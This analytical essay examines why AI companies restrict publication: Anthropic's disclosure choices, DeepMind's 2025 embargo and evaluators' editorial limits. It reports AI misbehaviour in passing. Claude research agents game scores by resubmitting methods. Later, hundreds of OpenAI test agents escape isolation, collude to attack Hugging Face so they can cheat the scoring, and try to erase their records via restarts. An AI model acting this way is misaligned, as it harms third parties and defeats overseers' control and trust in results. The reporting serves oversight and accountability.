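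In 2022 Anthropic did publish much of its method for training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the public couldn't yet try Claude. For a company worried about the pace of AI, holding back the product was probably a more useful precaution than holding back the method, because ChatGPT probably sped up the field more than any paper on RLHF did.

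Some observers suspect that OpenAI heard about Claude anyway and that this encouraged it to build ChatGPT, but nobody has shown this. If they are right, Anthropic gave up much more through its restraint than it achieved.

### Later releases

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and said that it advanced the frontier. Later Claude models have regularly done the same. In October 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available.

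Critics say these releases broke an understanding that Anthropic would build frontier models to study them, but release one only after a competitor had released something as good. Some early investors say they got this understanding from private conversations with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Some employees have said it was a strategy at the time and never a commitment.

The 2023 post supports the employees on this point. In it, Anthropic promised to be careful about demonstrations but did not promise to stay behind its competitors. The best case for the later releases is Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need frontier models, because some dangers appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large ones. These models are expensive, and a company that always sold the second-best product might not be able to pay for them.

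It doesn't fully answer the critics. In 2023, Anthropic treated a large gap between Claude and its public competitors as a reason to delay release. By that reasoning, a company should be most reluctant to release a model that is ahead of all others, yet Anthropic now routinely releases such models. Circumstances may have justified a new strategy, but critics also complain that Anthropic never clearly announced one.

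### Why the rule is hard to test

Anthropic uses its capabilities research to improve its own models. As in the worked example at the start, a laboratory that is already ahead can extend its lead by keeping a new method to itself, without slowing progress at the frontier.

The effect of Anthropic's rule therefore depends on how its models compare with its competitors'. While its models were behind the best ones, Anthropic could use a secret method without advancing the frontier. Now that its models are often the best, each improvement it makes in private advances the frontier, and the secrecy mainly limits how many others can keep up. That limit still matters to anyone who fears a race among many companies, but a purely commercial company would want it too.

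Other decisions could help distinguish the motives. If Anthropic published a valuable safety method that its competitors could use, it would be accepting a commercial cost, so guarding secrets could not be its only concern. Withholding a useful method that would not help any competitor against it would suggest that it worries about speeding up the field. But outsiders seldom learn about research that a company didn't publish, so in practice they have to judge by the work it did publish.

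Even costly decisions can have several explanations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reports Amodei's reply to criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company a lot, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and publishing extensive safety reports. He acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions were costly but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. Some of the listed decisions also concerned a different worry. Anthropic's strict filtering of dangerous biology, for example, is a precaution against misuse.

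### Constitutional AI

A model trained only to be helpful will also help with harmful requests. Developers had usually addressed this with RLHF, which typically needs tens of thousands of human judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced people's judgements about harm with those of an AI model that followed roughly ten written principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

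In the first stage, the model revises its own answers. In the researchers' example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When told to identify anything harmful in its answer, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then rewrites the answer to advise against hacking. The researchers repeat this process several times with principles drawn at random, then train a model on the final versions.

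The second stage is like RLHF. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request, and an AI model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, which then guides further training. People still judged which answers were more helpful, so the method replaced only part of the human work.

Crowdworkers who compared models with 52 billion parameters preferred the new models to ones trained on human judgements of harm. The new models were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often dodged difficult questions because workers had rewarded it for that. This time, Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The new method was designed to avoid evasion, so this instruction must account for some of its advantage.

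They also tested how well AI models could judge 438 pairs of answers. When the models reasoned step by step, they performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match them.

#### What it was worth

A company that uses this method needs fewer paid workers. It can also change its rules faster because it can rewrite a principle without collecting thousands of new judgements. Bai and colleagues listed this speed among their motives. They published many of their principles and prompts along with sample answers, so another developer could start from Anthropic's materials.

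Anthropic knew that Constitutional AI was relevant to the pace of AI progress. In a 2023 post, it warned that progress could become especially fast once AI helped with AI research, and said an early sign of this was that Constitutional AI had reduced its need for human feedback. It published the method anyway because it considered the work alignment research.

The publication is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wasn't concerned only with its secrets, though the company may not have given up much by publishing. Three months later, OpenAI described a similar technique in GPT-4's system card, so Anthropic probably couldn't have kept the advantage for long. The paper also brought Anthropic credit, and customers may like to know which principles a chatbot follows. Publishing it also shows that Anthropic will accept speeding up the field somewhat if it expects a large enough benefit to safety.

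### Automated alignment researchers

Constitutional AI used a model to judge answers. By 2026, Anthropic was using models to invent and test safety methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to copies of Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier version on Anthropic's blog had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because the experiment covered only faults that researchers already know how to measure.

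There were ten such faults, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five copies of Claude worked on the same fault in parallel, each repeating these steps:

1. Claude reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checks the code and rejects it if it uses test data or imitates a stronger model.
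3. The approved code trains a small public model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program tests the trained model and posts the score where all five copies can see it.

They continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

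A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results of the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one test lowers the score sharply. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, while an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

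#### How well they did

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test that Claude had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience and proposed ideas for seven of the faults. Claude beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five copies of Claude, at about $4 an hour each, would cost $128 for 6.4 hours, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

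The comparison favours Claude because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its advantage was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. More surprisingly, Claude did no better when it started from a human researcher's idea than when it chose its own direction.

The researchers found Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. They did not report any methods from these attempts. They warn that a model trying harder to avoid detection might cheat more without being caught.

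In a last experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The training used only about 2,400 examples. But the researchers used the same audit to choose the winning method and to score it, and the audit covered only the ten faults, while the usual training has to deal with many others.

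#### What the paper gave away

Anthropic released the code and added in its own summary that the winning solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If that ratio refers to training examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million. A competitor might like to know this but couldn't do much with it, and a company that guarded every secret would have left out the figure.

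The code is more important because the same loop could improve any ability that a test can measure. A developer could replace the deception tests with programming tests and remove the safety rules. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. By that reasoning, the loop might work even better for making models more capable. It would still need changes, since training a frontier model takes far more than half an hour on one chip.

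The paper also demonstrates a capability, since it shows Claude outperforming experienced people at part of their job. It was the second such demonstration in a few months. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed people on another alignment problem, and had released their code too. These papers are hard to reconcile with the caution about demonstrations that led Anthropic to keep the first Claude private.

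Safety is a strong reason to publish them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. If AI speeds up model development, safety research will have to speed up too, and other companies will need ways to do that.

But the paper is weaker evidence of commercial sacrifice than Constitutional AI is. Developers who run the code with Claude, as Chen and colleagues did, have to pay Anthropic to use the model. Mowshowitz interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if the plan fails. The paper came out two months before the filing and was good publicity because it showed that Claude could do research. The competitors were presumably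 working on the same thing, so the code may not have saved them much time.

### The rule since 2023

Anthropic's website still carried the 2023 rule word for word in July 2026, but the company's other commitments about the pace of AI have changed. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticized the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling dangerous models). It no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also pointed to the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry did too.

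This makes the 2023 explanation harder to accept as it stands, though none of it directly concerns publication. Because Anthropic is now trying to speed up its own research, its secrecy can still slow only other developers, and that part of the original reason also suits its business.

Anthropic could reply that this is consistent. Calvin quotes the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic believes that it is more careful than its competitors, it will think the world is safer when it is ahead, and will withhold capabilities research to stay there. Anyone with that view has no reason to separate the two motives, and outsiders can't tell from publication decisions which one came first.

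## Google DeepMind's publication restrictions of 2025

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, made it harder for its scientists to publish. Those who spoke to reporters attributed this to concerns about Google's competitors and about papers that would have made Google's products look bad. Anthropic, by contrast, says it withholds capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI.

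### What the Financial Times reported

On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times described the new rules, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they said the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its edge in AI. Papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) had to wait six months if the company considered them "strategic", and authors needed several approvals before they could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to release some papers at all.

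According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), three former scientists told the newspaper that the company least wanted to release papers that contained results competitors could use or that made Gemini, Google's family of AI models, look weak beside models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. An Arabic summary, El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, describes two papers that DeepMind blocked. One found Gemini less capable and less safe than GPT-4. The other revealed security flaws in ChatGPT, and DeepMind feared that publishing it would look like an attack on OpenAI.

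The scientists linked the change to April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI laboratory. After that, teams working on Gemini products got more resources than teams doing research. Investors also worried that Google had fallen behind OpenAI.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. According to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*, it added that it still shared hundreds of papers a year and took part in major AI events. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary, DeepMind also argued that the rules let researchers know early what they would be able to publish. A source close to DeepMind said of the ChatGPT paper that the company doesn't block security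 research. It follows a policy of responsible disclosure, which gives the maker of a faulty product time to fix it before anyone publishes the fault.

DeepMind's reply contradicts little of the report. A company can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that matter most to its competitors. Early notice that a paper won't be published could spare researchers a year of work on it, but it doesn't explain why the company objects to the paper. DeepMind also said it was balancing research against strategic and competitive interests, which comes close to confirming the motive the scientists described.

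### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts the papers by the harm that publishing them could do.

| Kind of paper | Would competitors learn a secret? | Could it advance the field? | Other harm to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method used in Gemini | Yes | Yes | Little |
| A test in which Gemini does worse than GPT-4 | Only if it covers unreleased versions or internal details | Very little | Bad publicity |
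| Security flaws in ChatGPT | No | Very little | Worse relations with OpenAI |

Both worries apply to a new method, and the reports are not enough to fully separate them. According to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, one current researcher doubted that Google would release its 2017 transformer paper today. That paper gave OpenAI, Google's strongest competitor, the basic design for its GPT models and sped up the whole field, so either worry would have been reason enough to withhold it.

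But none of the scientists quoted in these reports said that DeepMind wanted to slow AI down. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the restrictions would hold back progress, which she considered a harm. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins, as readily as it once did. AlphaFold is a weak example, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI, where Google was competing with OpenAI for customers.

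The nearest thing to an argument from inside DeepMind about speeding up the field came later. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety, said that companies might need to stop their algorithmic progress from spreading too far. He called this a common position but was fairly uncertain about it. He was speaking only for himself, about how much outside auditors should see. The argument concerns how many developers can build advanced AI, so a company could accept it and also be guarding its lead.

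### Papers about weaknesses

Neither worry explains very well why DeepMind would stop a paper showing that Gemini is worse than GPT-4. Such a paper would give away little, because OpenAI could run the same tests on Gemini. If the researchers had used an unreleased version or traced a fault to Google's training data, reviewers could have asked them to cut those details. The paper would also do little to speed up the field, because poor results give other labs little reason to copy a model, although engineers sometimes learn from a method that failed.

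Concern for Google's reputation is a better explanation. A business choosing between the two models would want to know that one was less safe, and would take the finding more seriously if it came from Google's own scientists.

The ChatGPT paper is harder to explain by competition, because a company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have been glad to publish it. DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing Gemini's faults, which would again be a worry about reputation. Delay can also be justified on security grounds, because criminals could use a published flaw before OpenAI had fixed it.

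Responsible disclosure normally ends in publication, though. Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues published their method for measuring OpenAI's models after a 90-day wait. If DeepMind was following the same practice, the ChatGPT paper should have come out after a similar wait. The scientists said the company had blocked the paper, and outsiders can't check who was right without knowing which paper it was.

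Stopping such papers particularly harms safety, because safety researchers spend much of their time looking for faults in models. A reviewer worried about secrets or the pace of AI could let most of their findings through, but one protecting Gemini's image would object most to the worst faults, which users and other researchers most need to know about.

Missing results can have more mundane explanations. In the same interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Shah about criticism that DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro hid inconvenient information. The report gave no figures for a test of hacking ability that had helped DeepMind conclude the model was below its danger threshold. Shah said the test was still changing, and that publishing figures would have meant explaining next time why the new ones weren't comparable. He also described Google as "paranoid" about saying it is doing something,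 because it wants to be sure it can keep doing it. Such caution might delay an unflattering paper without anyone wanting to hide its findings, but it can't explain why unflattering papers would meet more resistance than others.

### What a six-month embargo can do

Suppose DeepMind finishes a useful method and starts using it immediately. Under the six-month embargo, competitors who would need *r* months to find the method themselves get it after *r* months or six months, whichever is shorter. The table gives the number of months before competitors have the method.

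| DeepMind's decision | Competitors would need 4 months | Competitors would need 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 0 | 0 |
| Publish after six months | 4 | 6 |
| Never publish | 4 | 18 |

If competitors need four months to develop a method themselves, a six-month embargo protects Google as well as permanent secrecy would. Competitors have already had the method for two months when the paper appears, so they learn only the details from it. Four months is plausible, since DeepSeek needed about that long to match o1's published results.

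The embargo protects the eighteen-month method for six months, and the paper then gives it to competitors twelve months before they would have found it themselves. A company seldom knows in advance which kind of method it has. If the two are equally likely, an embargo gives five months of protection on average and permanent secrecy gives eleven. A company that wanted to protect its lead would therefore use the embargo for methods it expected others to find soon and refuse to publish the rest. DeepMind's reported mixture of delays and refusals fits this approach, although nobody has said that it sorted papers in this way.

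The embargo delays the field's use of the method by the same four or six months. Whether it also delays the frontier depends on who is leading. If Google leads, the embargo doesn't delay the frontier, because Google is already using the method. If OpenAI leads, as Google's investors feared in 2025, the embargo keeps the method from the company most likely to advance the frontier with it, and could delay that advance by up to six months. A company that has fallen behind may therefore slow AI down by keeping secrets, even if it only wants to catch up.

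The embargo harms DeepMind's researchers most when Google gives away least by eventually publishing. A competitor can publish the four-month method first and take the credit, while the researchers wait another two months to show what they did. They would still be first to publish the eighteen-month method. One scientist told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish was a "career killer".

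If the method makes models safer, the delay also hurts the public, because other developers' customers go without the improvement for four or six months. Unlike the companies that Carlini's group notified, those developers don't know there is anything to fix.

### Nicholas Carlini's departure

Carlini left DeepMind a few weeks before the Financial Times report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), posted on March 5, he wrote that he had joined Google Brain in 2018 because it was by far the best place to do open research, but that he no longer believed DeepMind's leadership supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules.

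He described two beliefs that the leadership did not share. The first was that research on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. The second was that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the enthusiasm of a press release or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". The second suggests that reviewers objected to the wording of papers as well as their contents. That points towards concern about reputation or legal risk, since softer wording wouldn't protect a secret.

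Carlini did not want companies to publish everything. He was joining Anthropic for a year, and said people there shared his view. They don't consider training the best models and designing products to be research, so they keep that work private. They publish safety research because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how, so safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He added that every company also needs people to apply known safety research to its products, and that these people needn't publish.

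This distinction works well for a newly discovered security flaw but less well for RLHF, which belongs in both categories. It also deals only with competition. Someone worried about the pace of AI could agree that safety should never be a competitive advantage and still want to withhold a safety method that makes models much more capable.

Carlini's account is valuable because he put his name to it, but it omits the most useful evidence: which papers caused trouble and what the reviewers said about them. He gave his specific complaints to his Google colleagues and saw no compelling public interest in publishing them. He based his description of Anthropic on more than twenty hours of conversations before he started work there, and he acknowledged that he had received assurances that others might not get. The Financial Times report also describes difficulty getting approval, but its sources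 were anonymous, so the two accounts may not be entirely independent.

Some former staff may have had another reason to keep quiet. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some British DeepMind contracts forbade employees to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. In October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce this against people who left. Google later said it had removed the restriction on former employees from new contracts, but did not say whether it would change existing ones. The clause is evidence that Google cares about its reputation, but it doesn't show how reviewers judged any particular paper.

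### After the report

DeepMind continued to publish safety research. Shah said in December 2025 that it had published more about its safety evaluations than most companies, including tests of whether models can act stealthily and understand their own situation. DeepMind researchers also published the paper on opaque serial depth, the measure of unwritten reasoning. Also in December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which was to include joint publications and access to DeepMind's private models and data. All of this is compatible with an embargo on valuable generative-AI methods. It is also weak evidence about whether DeepMind withholds unflattering papers, since a company can publish a test while holding back a comparison in which its own product loses.

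In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described keeping research private as a general habit of AI companies that slowed the exchange of ideas. It isn't clear whether DeepMind still had the six-month embargo by then. The leadership that Carlini criticised changed in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control.

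#### Did the rules drive people away?

That month, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where researchers and engineers work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to do research.

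The evidence for this is weak. The two ratios are more than three years apart, so they can't show whether departures increased after the rules changed. Growth could also explain part of the fall in the ratio. If a laboratory doubles in size while each person's chance of leaving stays the same, twice as many people leave. If hiring stays constant, a ratio of 12 to 1 then becomes 6 to 1. DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year over roughly this period, enough to double in three years.

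Employees had many other reasons to leave. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned competitors' large cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Publication rules weren't on that list, although one former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory ended up building products. Fortune (2026) described repeated delays to a new Gemini model and a dispute with staff over defence contracts. Alex Turner, a research scientist, left over one of those contracts, as he explains in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

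The leavers' destinations don't suggest that most wanted freedom to publish either. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes much about how it builds its best models. Safety researchers may have found Anthropic more open about their own work, as Carlini expected to. He and some of the Financial Times's sources gave publication rules as a direct reason for leaving, so DeepMind clearly lost some people over the rules, but the Zeki figures can't show how many.

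## What outside evaluators may publish

Companies can restrict outsiders' findings as well as their own scientists' papers. Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators test their models under agreements that limit what the evaluators may publish. An evaluator's report describes how a system behaves and usually contains little about how to build one, so fear of speeding up the field is seldom a good reason to restrict it. Disputes over these reports therefore make it easier than most disputes do to see what else a company wants to protect.

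### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

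Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that the companies feared revealing trade secrets. The companies worried that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company, could take what they learned to a competitor. One of the sources said that under the safeguards being discussed, company employees would watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

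The second safeguard would do little for someone worried about the pace of AI, who would object just as much if an evaluator passed a useful method to a university. It does protect secrets, but only partly, because an evaluator could leave one company and immediately join a competitor unless the contract also required a waiting period.

Anthropic told Reuters that not all of its discussions could accurately be described as seeking significant control. It said returning evaluators control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions.

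These replies don't necessarily contradict the sources, because the talks were moving quickly. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by October 8. The evidence for the earlier demands comes from anonymous sources, but Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses.

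A company that wants only to protect its secrets needs to be able to redact a report, but doesn't need the power to approve it. That power would also let it block a conclusion that contains no secret, such as a finding that its model often lies. Anthropic has a point that a new evaluator may not recognise a secret, but it could solve this by reading the draft and redacting it. OpenAI's stated position therefore fits a worry about secrets better than Anthropic's position on new firms does.

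Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. When Anthropic announced this in September, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report its findings.

In Reuters' account, neither company mentioned speeding up the field, although Anthropic gives that as its reason for not publishing capabilities research. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that information people need to judge a model's risks can also be what a company considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

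### The Hugging Face report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 2026. Two of its staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the records. A planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits.

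OpenAI agreed that the evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact anything else that wasn't already public, and it sent them redactions on August 12, 20 and 24. The evaluators also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI.

Reuters describes this editing accurately but simplifies what the evaluators said about its effect. According to Reuters, they said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But their statement on the report's first page makes an exception for redactions noted in the text, so some of those may have been important. The evaluators say the missing details about interruptions to the agents' runs were not material, but they don't say the same about the missing information on how OpenAI trained and used the main model in the attack.

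#### What was missing

The table sorts the main omissions. The second column gives the report's stated reason for each one, and the other columns are judgements based on what the report reveals about it.

| Missing material | Stated reason | Secret? | Useful for building AI? | Security-sensitive? | Embarrassing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI trained and used the main model | Intellectual property | Yes | Possibly | Can't tell | Can't tell |
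| Most of the direct quotations from agents' reasoning | Intellectual property | Yes | Very little | Can't tell | Possibly |
| The agents' budgets and some other quantities | Intellectual property | Yes | Very little | Probably not | Probably not |
| How often agents' runs restarted, and how the agents studied this | Intellectual property | Yes | Very little | Possibly | Probably not |
| Names of some outside services | Nobody had publicly linked them to the incident | Not OpenAI's | No | Possibly | Possibly, for those services |

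The budgets are the clearest case of a secret that would hardly speed up AI development if published. Each agent's budget limited how much work it could do, and OpenAI removed the figures. It also had the evaluators replace part of one agent's name with "[big]", apparently because the name revealed the size of its budget. A competitor might use such a number to guess at OpenAI's costs.

The limit on quotations is harder to explain. The evaluators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the evaluators to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from customers partly to prevent distillation, but a hundred short passages would be almost useless for distillation, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. A competitor might learn something about OpenAI's training from the style of the reasoning,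 but the 30 published passages already show that style.

A wish to avoid embarrassment doesn't explain the limit well either, because the evaluators chose which passages to keep. In one they kept, an agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but noted that its "peers" were doing it and decided to continue. OpenAI would have gained little by hiding milder passages and leaving that one in.

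The information about training could raise both worries if it described a new method, because competitors could copy it and the whole field might benefit. Details only of which team had used the model wouldn't help anyone build anything. Outsiders can't tell which kind of information it is, but they have good reason to want to know. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier said a full investigation should examine whether misbehaviour could be traced to particular training runs. The information other developers need to avoid a similar incident may also be what a competitor wants.

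Publishing the details about restarts could also create a security risk. Some agents aimed to erase parts of their records by causing a restart, and a later model that read the report might try the same thing. However, OpenAI's stated reason was intellectual property, and the evaluators don't mention this risk.

OpenAI left in the report's description of how hundreds of agents divided up their work, set up mailboxes and learned to prove who had sent a message. The evaluators thought the group had achieved things that a single agent probably couldn't have. This demonstrates a capability, and some of the detail could help a developer that wanted its agents to work in large teams. OpenAI may have thought the public needed to know about the danger. But it removed the size of an agent's budget and kept several pages on cooperation between agents, which suggests it was thinking mainly about its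 secrets when it edited the report.

#### What the record can't settle

If OpenAI wanted to protect its reputation, the evidence would most likely be in the changes to tone and emphasis. A change of tone can make a report fairer, but it can also make a serious failure sound routine. Outsiders can't compare the drafts with the final version because the drafts aren't public.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the evaluators knew while writing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting, but they stand by their conclusions. A company can therefore influence a report even if it removes nothing from the text. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, described the same problem to Reuters. She said evaluators know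 they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

It can also limit which questions the evaluators ask. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the team's Redwood researcher (Greenblatt, 2026), lists several subjects that the agreement with OpenAI excluded. These included how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had broken into computer systems, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would be effective. According to the full report, the evaluators also did not study how the behaviour arose during training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

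OpenAI had no need to redact answers to questions that nobody investigated. The agreement may have excluded information about weak safeguards because it could help an attacker or because it would embarrass the company. Limited time may also explain the exclusions, since METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and this one began as a two-day visit. OpenAI had spoken publicly about some of the excluded events, including the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so it can't have been trying to keep all of them secret.

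At OpenAI's request, the evaluators considered whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They concluded that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible and this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The finding is useful to anyone designing such a test, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because it puts some of the blame on the test.

The evaluators' freedom to describe the gaps in their evidence seems to have helped them. In their second draft, they warned that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back to study a larger set of records, which they estimated contained just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A company has less reason to fill such gaps if it can stop evaluators from mentioning them.

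### The open letter

In September 2026, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why evaluators need more than control over their findings. They may be free to publish every conclusion they reach but lack access to the records they need to reach the most important ones. They may also soften a criticism because the company could refuse to invite them back. Protection from retaliation would address that, but it would be hard to enforce while companies choose their own evaluators, because a company can easily find another reason for not renewing a contract.

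The letter's position on redaction may be closer to the companies' than it appears. An evaluator can control its conclusions while a company removes secrets from the supporting detail, and OpenAI says it accepts roughly this arrangement. The two sides will disagree when readers need the removed detail to judge a conclusion.

Nobody has yet settled how to handle such cases. In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page accord with four safety measures. Independent evaluation was one of them, but the accord contained no rules for how the reviews should work. Without agreed standards or a law, evaluators have to negotiate their terms with the companies they evaluate.

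### A disclosure ladder

One way to handle these disputes is to give different readers different levels of access. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of practice with a four-level "disclosure ladder", intended to reconcile openness with commercial confidentiality and the need to contain dangerous information. The code is meant to let independent reviewers inspect and challenge a safety claim, rather than to certify that a system is safe. A ladder could help with this if it let some reviewers see evidence that the company doesn't publish.

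Navaie, of Lancaster University, argues that independent checks of alignment research are rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small enough that the true share could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all the papers himself, but independent checking is probably still uncommon.

The Hugging Face report can serve as a test. The division below was invented for this test and is not Navaie's list of levels.

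| Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The conclusions, the methods, the limitations and a description of what is missing |
| Researchers who apply | All of the quotations that the evaluators selected |
| Vetted readers who sign a confidentiality agreement | The agents' full records, including budgets and restarts |
| Vetted readers on OpenAI's premises | How OpenAI trained and used the main model |

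The arrangement works well for someone worried about general spread. Suppose the information about training includes a useful new method, and ten vetted readers learn it. They can check whether the training explains the agents' behaviour. If they keep to the agreement, no other developer can use the method, so the field advances no faster than if OpenAI had told nobody.

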